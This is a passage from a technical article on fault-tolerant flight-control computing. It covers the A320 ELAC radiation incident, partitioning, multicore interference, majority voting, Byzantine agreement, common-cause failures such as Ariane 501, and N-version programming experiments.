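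Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that its analysis of the event had shown that "intense solar radiation" may corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) the same day. It required airlines to replace or modify every affected ELAC before the aircraft's next flight after 29 November. The only exception allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. According to the directive, an uncommanded elevator movement could, in the worst case, exceed the aircraft's structural limits.

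The affected computers had version L104, and the remedy was to go back to the previous version, L103+. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reported about 6,000 affected aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 still needed the fix, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, the Belgian centre that monitors solar activity.

Airbus's explanation involves a single event upset, a transient fault in which one high-energy particle flips a stored bit. The wrong value is lost when the computer next writes to that location, so investigators may find no trace of it.

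The Sun is an unlikely source of the particle. In *Expert comment*, Ryden and Dyer (2025), radiation specialists at the University of Surrey, found Airbus's word "intense" puzzling because radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day. A large solar event occurred on 11 November, 12 days after the flight. SIDC considers a cosmic ray, a particle from outside the solar system, the most plausible cause.

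Normal radiation is enough to flip bits. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of the November event, when radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times its usual level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, the usual rate is about 6 per hour per gigabyte, and a computer with one megabyte of such memory would have an error about every 170 hours. The rate varies greatly between types of chip, but this estimate suggests that bit flips are routine in a fleet of thousands of aircraft. If a bit flip was the cause in this case, it is harder to explain why the barriers inside the aircraft did not contain it than why it occurred.

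*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how airliners contain memory errors caused by particle strikes. Their memory typically stores extra check bits and corrects simple errors, but this does not cover the small memories inside the processor. Redundant computers are the main protection, because one particle affects only one of them. Software can add further protection. The A380's landing gear system, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If one copy became corrupted, the software could restore it from another. Because one copy was inverted, a fault that wrote the same value to all three places would not make them appear to agree.

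Daniels guesses that L104 introduced new functions that the computer's other half or another computer did not cross-check, and that the software lacked protection such as triple copies. This fits the decision to go back to L103+, and the NTSB's record also refers to a concern about the design of the ELAC software. The BEA notice is also consistent with another explanation. If the nose dropped during a switchover, the comparison may have cut off the faulty computer as intended. The weakness may then have been a wrong command that acted for too long before the cutoff, or a poor handover to the other ELAC. No published finding establishes which happened.

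Even the link to radiation remains unproven. SIDC reports that Airbus tested several scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out all but a radiation upset, but it names no source for this. The strength of that argument also depends on how fully the scenarios covered the possible causes. EASA has been more cautious than Airbus. Its emergency directive does not mention radiation and describes a malfunction of the ELAC only as a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July 2026, repeats that wording and still calls the assessment preliminary. The NTSB's record lists the investigation as ongoing. Its investigators examined the ELACs at their manufacturer, Thales, and sent other components from the aircraft to their makers for testing.

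### Several programs on one processor

A separate computer for every function would isolate faults well, but the boxes, wiring and cooling would add a lot of weight. Newer airliners therefore run many functions on shared computers. A maintenance log may then share a processor with a function that the aircraft needs to fly safely, and a mistake in the log program must not disturb that function. ARINC 653, an industry standard for the operating systems of such computers, divides the processor into partitions, each with its own memory and processor time.

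To isolate memory, a circuit in the processor checks every address a program uses against a table of the addresses that belong to its partition. Only the operating system can change the table. If a logging program tries to write to a flight program's memory, the circuit blocks the write and returns control to the operating system, which can stop or restart the logging program without stopping the others. Partitions exchange data only through channels that the designers defined in advance. A receiving program can check whether a message is too old to use.

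The operating system divides processor time according to a fixed timetable, much like the one on a time-triggered bus. In a 20-millisecond cycle, the flight program might get the first 5 milliseconds, a fuel program the next 3 and the maintenance log program the next 4, with the remaining 8 in reserve. If the log program enters an endless loop, a hardware timer interrupts it at the end of its slot, and the flight program starts on time in the next cycle. Under a strict timetable, a program that finishes early leaves the rest of its slot unused. Designers accept this waste because the timetable makes each program's timing depend much less on what the others do.

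The separation has gaps that designers must close individually. Some devices, such as network interfaces, write to memory without going through the processor's address check, so they need their own check. Programs also share the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the flight program's slot begins, the cache may be full of another program's data, and the flight program runs slowly until it has reloaded its own. Designers can empty the cache at every switch, or measure how long the program takes when it starts with an empty cache and make the slot long enough. Researchers have proved mathematically that some small operating systems keep the partitions separate, assuming the hardware works as described.

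Partitions mainly contain software faults. All the programs on a computer still share one power supply, one clock and one processor, so they belong to a single fault-containment region. A critical function needs copies on other computers, however well the partitions work.

### Interference between cores

A multicore chip contains several processors, called cores, that run at the same time. A timetable on one core cannot stop a program on another from competing for the same memory. Aviation regulators use the term "interference channel" for any shared path through which one program can slow another, and they expect manufacturers to identify these channels and show that their effects are acceptable.

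The delays can be large. Suppose that the flight program needs 1 millisecond of calculation and 20,000 memory accesses of 100 nanoseconds each. Running alone, it takes

1 + 20,000 × 0.0001 = 3 milliseconds,

which fits easily into its slot of 5. Now suppose that three other cores use the memory heavily, and every access has to wait for one access from each of them. An access then takes 400 nanoseconds, and the program needs

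1 + 20,000 × 0.0004 = 9 milliseconds.

A flight program can miss its deadline even when every program stays inside its own memory and time slot. A shared cache can add to the delay, because the other cores push out the flight program's data, so it must access main memory more often. Designers can reserve part of the cache for each core, but the cores still share main memory.

The simplest remedy is to leave the other cores idle while the critical program runs, but this gives up much of the benefit of a multicore chip. A less wasteful approach is to set a limit on memory use. In the example, the flight program has 2 milliseconds to spare. If each competing access delays it by at most 100 nanoseconds, it can tolerate

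2 milliseconds ÷ 100 nanoseconds = 20,000

competing accesses per slot, or about 6,600 for each of the other three cores. Hardware counters in the chip record the accesses. When a core reaches its limit, the counter triggers an interrupt, and the operating system halts that core until the slot ends.

A fixed limit halts the other cores even when the flight program is running well ahead of schedule. Another type of safety net measures the flight program's progress. Engineers first run the program alone and record how much of its work it has completed at each moment. In operation, a monitor compares the program's progress with this record and pauses the other cores when the delay exceeds a threshold. The threshold must leave enough time for the monitor to react. If the monitor checks every 0.25 milliseconds and takes up to 0.05 milliseconds to pause the other cores, the flight program can lose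 another 0.3 milliseconds after crossing the threshold. If the program has 2 milliseconds to spare, the threshold can be at most 1.7 milliseconds. A lower threshold gives more margin but interrupts the other programs more often.

Either safeguard works only if the programs on the other cores can wait. If two cores run programs that both have urgent deadlines, pausing one so that the other finishes on time makes the paused program miss its own deadline. The designer then has to limit the memory use of both in advance, or put them on separate computers.

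## Voting among redundant copies

When copies of a flight program run on separate computers, one computer may send a wrong rudder command while the others send the right one. A voter compares the commands and passes on the one sent by most of the computers. However, the voter can fail too, and it can only find a majority if healthy computers produce matching results.

### Von Neumann's majority organ

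In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how accurate a machine can be if every part of it sometimes malfunctions. One of his building blocks, the majority organ, has three binary inputs and one binary output, which should match at least two of the inputs.

Suppose that all three inputs should carry the same signal, and that each is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two inputs are wrong or all three are, which has the probability

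3h²(1 − h) + h³ = 3h² − 2h³.

The organ itself malfunctions with probability e and then gives the opposite of the majority. Its output is therefore wrong if it works and the majority is wrong, or if it malfunctions and the majority is right. The probability of a wrong output is

h′ = (1 − e)(3h² − 2h³) + e(1 − 3h² + 2h³) = e + (1 − 2e)(3h² − 2h³).

In a long calculation, the outputs of one stage become the inputs of the next, so the formula applies again and again. The error can settle only at a level where h′ equals h. One such level is always ½, where the output is no better than a coin toss. Dividing out that solution leaves

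(1 − 2e)h² − (1 − 2e)h + e = 0,

with the solutions

h = ½ (1 ± √((1 − 6e) ÷ (1 − 2e))).

The expression under the root is positive only if e is below 1/6, and the error then settles at the lower solution. For an organ error of 8 per cent, this is 10.7 per cent, which von Neumann gives as about 10. An input error of 30 per cent falls to 26, 22 and 19 per cent over successive votes, and continues down to that level. If the organ error is 20 per cent, even an input error of 10 per cent grows to 22, 27 and 31 per cent, and approaches 50.

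The limit of 1/6 applies when the three inputs are copies of one signal. Most of the organs in a useful circuit combine different signals, so a single wrong input may be enough to make the output wrong, and the error can rise to e + 3h in one step. Von Neumann's construction therefore builds three copies of each part of the circuit, votes on their outputs, and only then combines the results. To keep the error at or below h, this requires

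e + 3h′ ≤ h,

which has a useful solution only if e is below 0.73 per cent. This stricter limit belongs to his particular construction. He writes that it has "no absolute significance", because more rounds of voting at each step would relax it. The construction also roughly triples the number of organs with each added stage, so a chain of ten stages needs about 59,000. Von Neumann called it impractical.

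Von Neumann noted that a machine with a single final component can be no more reliable than that component. He proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of many lines and reading it as a 1 when nearly all of the lines carry a 1. Lala and Harper describe actuators with several inputs, which work on a similar principle because no single voter stands between the computers and the control surface.

### Three computers and a perfect voter

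Triple modular redundancy (TMR) applies the vote to whole computers. A voter is far simpler than a computer, so a first estimate can treat it as perfect. If each computer has a probability r of working until the end of the mission, and the three fail independently, the probability that at least two survive is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

This is the same polynomial as von Neumann's for an organ that never malfunctions. Its advantage over a single computer is

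R − r = r(1 − r)(2r − 1),

which is positive only while r exceeds one half. The table shows the effect for computers that each break once in 10,000 hours on average, with no repairs.

| Mission | One computer fails | Triple system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 1,000 hours | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 6,931 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8,760 hours (one year) | 58% | 62% |

The first of the three computers fails after 3,333 hours on average and the second 5,000 hours later, so the triple system lasts 8,333 hours on average, compared with 10,000 for one computer. TMR therefore suits a flight of a few hours with repairs afterwards, but not a space probe that has to work for years without spares.

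Repairs help only if mechanics know which computer has failed. Suppose the voter masks a broken computer without reporting it, and the aircraft takes off on another 10-hour flight. Both remaining computers now have to work, and the chance that one of them breaks is 0.2 per cent, twice the risk with a single computer.

### Exact and approximate agreement

A voter can compare results bit for bit if healthy computers always agree exactly. Lala and Harper give four conditions that ensure this:

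- The computers start in identical states, down to their registers and counters.
- They receive identical inputs in the same order, and every interrupt arrives at the same point in the program.
- They carry out the same operations.
- The slowest finishes within a fixed time of the fastest.

If the computers are kept in step, one that differs from the majority by even one bit is faulty, and the designer has no threshold to set (see "Detecting a fault with thresholds"). Software can keep them in step by exchanging signals at the end of every cycle, but that takes processor time and makes the programs harder to write. Draper's machines do it in hardware, with clocks that tick the same number of times in each channel. Lala and Harper write that a fault-tolerant computer can use as much as half of its processing capacity to manage redundancy. Voting does not protect against a design fault that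 all the copies share.

Under approximate agreement, each computer can run on its own clock, and the voter accepts results that lie within a threshold of each other. Lala and Harper object that closeness is meaningful only for physical quantities. Rudder commands of 4.0 and 4.1 degrees are close, but operating modes 4 and 5 may have nothing in common, and most messages between computers are of the second kind. They also cite tests in which none of five approximate voting methods was completely adequate for faults such as stuck values, drifts and brief spikes.

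Disagreement between healthy processors disabled all three primary flight-control computers of a China Airlines A330 as it landed at Taipei on 14 June 2020. AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* and the Aviation Safety Network reproduce the findings of Taiwan's investigators. At touchdown, the computers switched from their steering formulas for flight to those for the ground. The first computer's commanding and monitoring halves, which were not synchronised, were far out of step at that moment. Because the pilot was also moving the rudder pedals, the two halves' rudder commands differed by more than the threshold, and the computer became inoperative. Control passed to the second computer and then the third, but their halves were also far out of step, and both dropped out in the same way.

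The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, which all depend on these computers. The pilots braked by hand on the wet runway and stopped 30 feet before its end. A workshop later found no fault in the first computer. Airbus knew of no other case in 44.3 million flight hours of A330s and A340s with this type of rudder control. The spare computers gave no protection because all three computers had the same timing weakness and received the same pedal movements.

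### Mid-value selection

Sensor readings can't match bit for bit the way computer outputs can. Three healthy yaw-rate sensors might read 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 degrees per second. Mid-value selection sorts the readings and uses the middle one. If the third sensor sticks at 5, the computer still uses 2.1, whereas the average would jump to 3.0. However wrong one sensor is, the selected value stays within the range of the two healthy readings. The method needs no threshold and works from the first wrong sample.

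A selector that takes the middle of three sensor readings fails if two sensors are wrong in the same direction. Many designs therefore add a fault detector that disconnects a bad sensor and replaces its reading with a harmless value, often the middle of the normal range. Suppose the detector has replaced one sensor's reading with zero and the true yaw rate is 2. If a second sensor then sticks at 5, the selector chooses from 0, 2 and 5 and correctly gives 2. If it sticks at −5, the selector chooses from −5, 0 and 2 and gives zero, which is wrong but often tolerable.

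NASA's *System Agreement Failures* explains how adding a fault detector can make healthy computers disagree. Suppose the detector disconnects any sensor that differs from the last selected value by more than 1. The highest sensor reads 2.9, the lowest reads 1.1, and the middle one fluctuates around 2.0. One computer samples the middle sensor at 2.15, finds the lowest sensor 1.05 away, and disconnects it. Another samples the middle sensor a moment later at 1.85 and disconnects the highest one. Both computers may continue to use the middle sensor for a while, but they can select different values as the readings change.

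The computers can avoid this by agreeing on all three readings before they select one. In Lala and Harper's design, each sensor connects to one computer, which passes the reading to the others. Every computer then applies the same checks to the same three numbers and gets the same result. The hard part is ensuring that all the healthy computers receive the same number from each source, even if the source is faulty.

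### The Byzantine generals problem

A computer sends a bit by setting the voltage on a wire. Suppose one receiver reads anything above 2.4 volts as a 1, while another reads a 1 only above 2.6. Both are within their specifications and correctly read a normal signal of 0 or 5 volts. If a failing transmitter puts out 2.5 volts, the first receiver reads a 1 and the second reads a 0, even if they share a wire.

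In 1982 Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, described such faults through an allegory. Generals camped around a city have to agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them may be traitors who send different messages to different colleagues. In a computer system, the general who gives the order corresponds to the unit that supplies an input, and a traitor to a faulty unit. A solution has to meet two conditions:

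1. All healthy receivers use the same value.
2. If the sender is healthy, they use the value that it sent.

Three participants cannot meet both conditions if one of them may be faulty. The participants are a sender, S, and two receivers, A and B, which compare what they received.

Suppose first that B is faulty. S sends a 1 to both receivers, but B reports to A that it received a 0. A has a 1 from S and a 0 from B. Because S is healthy, the second condition requires A to use 1.

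Now suppose that S is faulty and sends a 1 to A and a 0 to B. Each correctly reports its value to the other. A has a 1 from S and a 0 from B, as before, so it must again use 1. By the same reasoning, B has a 0 from S and a 1 from A, so it must use 0. The two healthy receivers now use different values, which breaks the first condition. Further messages don't help if the faulty unit keeps its reports consistent. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems are often wrong, and cite a rigorous proof they published in 1980.

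A fourth participant, C, solves the problem. In the first round, S sends its value to A, B and C. In the second, each of the three forwards what it received to the other two. Each then has three values and takes the majority.

If C is faulty and S sent a 1, A has a 1 from S, a 1 from B and an arbitrary value from C. The majority is 1, and B gets the same result. If S is faulty and sent 1, 0 and 1, the receivers are all healthy and forward these values correctly, so each has 1, 0 and 1 and uses 1. The same procedure works for sensor readings if the receivers take the middle value instead of the majority. The procedure ensures only that the healthy computers agree. A faulty source can still lead them all to use a wrong value, so the machine also needs several sensors.

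Accepting approximate agreement does not reduce the number of participants needed. Lamport and colleagues suppose that three generals, one of them a traitor, could agree on a time of attack to within 10 minutes. The commander could then name one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who obtained a time up to 1:10 would attack, and one with a time of 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Both would end up with the same order, so the three generals would have reached exact agreement, which is impossible with a traitor among them.

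To tolerate f Byzantine faults at the same time, a system needs

- 3f + 1 fault-containment regions,
- 2f + 1 separate paths between them,
- f + 1 rounds of exchange, and
- a limit on how far their clocks can drift apart.

Tolerating one fault therefore requires four regions, three paths and two rounds, while tolerating two requires seven regions, five paths and three rounds. The number of regions follows from the fact that three computers cannot tolerate one fault. If six computers could tolerate two faults, three larger computers could each simulate two of the six and tolerate one. The number of messages also grows quickly. In the basic method, agreeing on one value takes 9 messages among four computers and 156 among seven, though a computer can combine many of them.

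The fourth region can be simpler than a full computer. For a machine with three processors, Draper added simple devices that only copy and forward data, each in its own region. Signed messages can also reduce the number of participants. If a faulty unit cannot alter a message without invalidating its signature, a receiver can prove what the sender sent, and the limit of 3f + 1 no longer applies. Against random faults, the signature can be a short calculated code that a broken computer is very unlikely to produce by accident.

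### SIFT and FTMP

According to RVS, a safety research group in Bielefeld, the Byzantine generals problem arose when researchers at SRI International in California tried to verify the operating system of SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an aircraft computer. In his notes on *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport credits Shostak with the method for four processors and Pease with extending it to larger numbers.

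SIFT was John Wensley's idea. The encyclopedia article *Byzantine fault* describes it as a set of general-purpose computers that exchanged messages in pairs to reach agreement even if some were faulty. Software handled nearly all of the fault tolerance. Several computers ran each important task, and before a computer used a result from an earlier task, its software collected the copies of that result and voted on them. The computers only had to stay roughly in step, because they voted between tasks and not at every instruction. This let the designers use ordinary processors, but the voting took up processor time.

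FTMP, the Fault-Tolerant Multiprocessor, did the same work in hardware. Its processors ran in groups of three, executing the same instructions in step, and circuits voted on the data passing between processors and memory. The machine could replace a failed processor with a spare. Programmers could therefore write software largely as if for a single computer. FTMP used the same model of processor as the automatic landing system of the Lockheed L-1011 airliner, and Lala and Harper count it among the predecessors of Draper's later computers.

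Draper's engineers had worked out part of the theory in 1973. After observing clocks that failed in this inconsistent way, they found that tolerating f bad clocks takes 3f + 1 clocks in total. They did not realise at the time that data could go wrong in the same way.

### Are Byzantine faults too rare to matter?

Many engineers were slow to accept these requirements. RVS attributes this partly to the number of processors and the computing time that the solutions need. Lala and Harper also report the objection that such strange faults can't occur in real life. They reply that the designer would have to prove it. If a channel breaks once in 10,000 hours and the whole system may fail only once in a billion, the proportion of faults that the design cannot handle must be below

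10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or 1 in 100,000. Engineers can't establish this from experience, because it would take about a billion hours of operation to collect 100,000 faults. The argument is weaker for less demanding systems. Lala and Harper give a limit of about one in-flight shutdown per million hours for an airliner's engine controller, and at the same channel failure rate that design could leave 1 fault in 100 unhandled.

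Four of the Space Shuttle's five computers ran identical programs for flight-critical functions, according to Sklaroff, who described the system for IBM. On 13 May 2008, during preparations for mission STS-124, a diode cracked in a unit that sent data to all four. The crack made some pulses on the data bus too small, and whether a computer could read them depended on the sensitivity of its receiver. Computer 4 disagreed with the others first. Three seconds later, computer 2 disagreed with both computer 4 and the remaining pair, and the countdown had to stop. The last two computers came to disagree during troubleshooting, leaving four healthy computers with four different versions of the data. Because four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, NASA attributes the split to fault-handling software that was not designed for Byzantine faults. Lala and Harper had noted in 1994 that the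 Shuttle used the two-round exchange for only some of its inputs.

In a laboratory about 25 years before NASA wrote its account, a technician fitted the wrong resistors to the end of a Shuttle data bus. Signals reflected off them and formed a standing wave, and the computers disagreed, two against two.

Laboratory tests on TTP/C, a data bus with a fixed timetable for cars and aircraft, produced a Byzantine fault in timing. Researchers bombarded a first-generation controller chip with heavy ions, which flipped bits in its memory. In some runs, the chip began to transmit slightly too early. Controllers with fast clocks accepted its messages and those with slow clocks rejected them, and the protocol then stopped the two groups from communicating. The whole system failed in several of the many thousands of runs. These tests show that an ordinary bit flip can cause a Byzantine fault, but not how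 often this happens in service. Later versions of the chip have better protection against bit flips.

The evidence for airliners is harder to judge. Driscoll, Hall and colleagues describe incidents in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* that, according to RVS, almost led authorities to ground a major fly-by-wire type. Daniels (2022) argues in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* that the Taipei landing was another case and that Lamport's solution would have prevented it. Driscoll (2021) agrees in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a message to a system safety mailing list, and mentions an earlier A330 case that its investigators did not recognise.

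The official findings on Taipei do not use the term, and the workshop found nothing broken in the first computer. Lamport and colleagues do cover this situation, in which two processors can get different values from a healthy source if they read it while it is changing. Taipei is therefore good evidence that redundant processors need to agree on their inputs, but weak evidence of how often broken hardware sends conflicting data. Daniels (2024), in *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*, more cautiously calls another incident an apparent variant of the problem. A thrust reverser stayed deployed on one engine when the crew abandoned that landing, and the aircraft veered towards the edge of the runway before it became airborne.

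None of these cases shows how often Byzantine faults occur, but the Shuttle's cracked diode alone makes it hard to assume that they never do. Lala and Harper maintain that meeting the requirements costs less than proving that every unhandled fault is rare enough. They designed such computers, but their argument is plausible for aircraft that already carry three or four channels, provided that the designers plan for the exchanges early. Driscoll, whose company, Honeywell, built the Boeing 777's cockpit computer system, says it has full protection against Byzantine faults. The designers of the 777's flight controls learned of the problem when their data network no longer had enough spare capacity for the full exchange, so they used a mechanism similar to signed messages, for which it is harder to prove how many faults are covered.

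## Faults that hit every copy at once

Voting and Byzantine agreement protect a machine from a stated number of bad channels, but they do not help when a single cause disables the majority. The reliability figures for redundant computers therefore depend on independence, the assumption that one channel's failure makes another's no more likely. Engineers call the failure of several copies from one cause a common-cause failure. At Taipei, one timing weakness disabled all three of the A330's primary computers.

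### The beta factor

Three isolated channels that each fail with a probability λ of 1 in 10,000 per hour have a 3λ² = 3 × 10⁻⁸ chance of losing the majority in a one-hour mission (see "Isolating components so that faults do not spread").

Now suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures come from something that breaks all three, such as an overheated equipment bay. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor, β. The probability of losing the system becomes

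3((1 − β)λ)² + βλ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁶,

or slightly over 1 in a million. The shared cause accounts for 97 per cent of that risk.

Adding channels barely improves reliability. A five-channel system keeps its majority until three channels have failed, so independent failures cause it to fail in only about 10λ³ = 10⁻¹¹ of missions, but the shared cause still makes it fail in 1 in a million. β would have to be no more than 1 in 100,000 to bring the shared term down to the 1 in a billion that the FAA accepts for a catastrophic failure.

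Nobody can measure a fraction this small, and even a rough value is hard to obtain. Lala and Harper wrote in 1994 that models for predicting common-cause failures either did not exist or were too immature for practical use. A designer who sets β at 1 per cent is mostly relying on judgement, and the calculated result is almost proportional to that guess.

### Four sources and three defences

Lala and Harper trace common-cause failures to four sources, leaving aside mistakes by operators:

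- temporary interference from outside, such as lightning, strong radio signals or heat;
- lasting interference or damage from outside, for instance by sand, dust or salt water;
- design faults that show themselves only some of the time;
- design faults that show themselves permanently.

No single theory covers all of these faults the way the Byzantine generals problem covers independent hardware faults, so Lala and Harper recommend three layers of defence. Avoidance keeps faults out of the design through mature components, established standards, automated design tools and mathematical specification methods. Removal finds the remaining faults by testing, including with deliberately inserted faults. Tolerance handles whatever is left during operation, using exception handlers, which take over when a program meets a condition it cannot process, and saved states from which a program can restart.

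If each layer stops 99 per cent of the faults that reach it, the proportion that gets past all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

Lala and Harper admit that this is not a rigorous analysis. Multiplying the three figures assumes that the layers miss different faults, but a false assumption in the requirements can mislead the designer, the tester and the programmer of the exception handler in the same way.

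### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's attitude and motion. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other ran as a spare. They were practically the same as the units on Ariane 4, so they were the kind of mature component that Lala and Harper recommend.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in a program that aligns the unit while the rocket stands still before launch. On Ariane 4, the program kept running for a while after lift-off so the launch team could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but its engineers preferred not to change software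 that worked.

Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed faster than its predecessor. About 37 seconds into the flight, the alignment program tried to convert a value related to that speed into a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. The value was too big, so the program raised an exception. The unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception. The spare stopped first, and the active unit followed almost at once for the same reason. The rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres.

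All three defences had missed the fault. During design, engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an exception. They protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent, and left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large safety margin. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody checked the margin against it. In the full-flight simulations, testers replaced the real units with software models. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have exposed the problem. In flight, a wrong number in an unnecessary program triggered the exception handler, which disabled both units.

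Shutting down a unit after an exception makes sense if the cause is a broken part, because the spare is probably healthy. The Board found that the Ariane programme had designed only for such random hardware faults. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes the opposite rule, that no sensor should stop sending its best available data. That can also be dangerous, as on Qantas Flight 72, when a faulty unit kept sending wrong angles marked as valid. Units that continue after an exception therefore need receivers that can recognise poor data.

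### Different designs for the same job

Identical copies share every design fault, so one remedy is to make the copies different, which engineers call design diversity. The Space Shuttle was an early example. It had four identically programmed primary computers and a fifth with the same hardware but separately written software. The crew could manually switch control to the fifth computer, which could continue the ascent or bring the Shuttle home. Lala and Harper report that the main requirement for this backup was that it not make the primary system less reliable.

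The fifth computer nevertheless stopped the first launch attempt, on 10 April 1981. It had to follow the data that the primary computers requested from the sensors, but an error at start-up had put some of those requests out of step with the expected timing. The four primary computers agreed with one another, so the error became apparent only when the backup tried to synchronise with them. NASA restarted the computers and launched two days later. Connecting the primary computers to a dissimilar backup system had introduced a new way to fail.

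Airbus uses two types of flight-control computer on each aircraft. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes the A380, whose primary and secondary computers have different processors, code-generation tools and functional specifications. The secondary computers omit elaborate functions such as stall protection, which makes them simpler and, in Airbus's view, more robust. The two halves of each computer, by contrast, have basically the same hardware design.

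The Airbus engineers describe two cases from service in which using different types of computer helped. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the equipment became unusually hot. Both elevator aileron computers stopped because a batch of them contained a component that could not withstand its full specified temperature range. On an A340, an odd fault in a single component temporarily disabled the logic of all three primary computers. The secondary computers, which were of another type, remained available. Both cases support the use of different hardware, but neither involved a programming mistake, so they provide little evidence about the benefit of writing the software twice.

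Keeping designs different has become harder as the number of component suppliers has fallen. Two teams that choose parts independently may well choose the same ones. Airbus therefore has its teams consult each other and select different components. This makes the teams somewhat less independent but guarantees that their products differ.

Boeing's first plan for the 777 went further. Lala and Harper describe 12 processors in three groups of four, each group with its own processor type and programming language. By 1994 the designers had reduced this to nine processors, still of three types, and a single language, Ada. They were still considering three different compilers, the programs that translate Ada into processor instructions. That arrangement protects against a flaw in one processor or compiler, but not against a mistake in Ada source code that all three compilers translate correctly.

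### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and a voter compares the results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other.

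Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different set for each version, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from all of them. In 1984 they ran all 27 versions on a million more cases and compared each version's 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs Knight and Leveson tested, 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In the worst cases, eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level.

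Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who never meet can still stumble over the same ones. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. A single version then fails with probability p, the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions written in complete isolation both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and the average of this over all inputs is

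E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

Independence would give p² alone. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in any other case joint failures are more common than independence predicts. For example, suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that a version fails on a tenth of those, and that it handles everything else correctly. One version fails on 1 input in 1,000. Independence predicts that two will fail together on 1 in a million, but the true figure is

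0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴,

or 100 times higher. The students' questionnaires fit this account, since they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were difficult.

Supporters of diversity objected that the programmers were students, most of them with only a few months of work experience, and that nobody had imposed a development method on them. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that some critics had described their work inaccurately. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults in the 27 versions and concluded that minor changes in the development environment would do little to reduce correlated failures.

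A better defence comes from the experiment's own data. In an average group of three versions, at least two fail together on about 37 tests in a million, while an average single version fails on 702. Voting would therefore have made the system about 19 times more reliable. If the versions had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. The experiment discredits that calculation, but it doesn't show that diversity is useless. Whether a 19-fold gain justifies writing three programs depends on how much better one program could become for the same money.

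Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions from deliberately different methods, A and B. The probability that both fail is then

p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. This is a reason to impose differences, as Airbus does with its components, instead of relying on isolated teams to produce them.

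Using different versions of a program doesn't help an engineer who must quantify the system's reliability. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is too rarely for any test to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to take the place of experiments.

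### One specification behind every version

Knight and Leveson scored each program against a specification they assumed was correct. But a specification can be wrong, and every version that follows it will then make the same mistake. Mulcare and Barton (1987) state in *N-Version Software Demonstration for Digital Flight Controls* that diverse software by definition cannot tolerate such faults.

Diversity can still help find specification errors earlier. Mulcare and Barton had four programmers write versions of a small flight-control system, and the programmers' questions led to corrections to the specification that the engineers might otherwise have missed. On Ariane 5, a second team might have stored the value that caused the failure in a larger format and avoided the exception. But the requirements would still have made that team's software run the alignment program after lift-off and shut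 down after any exception of its own.

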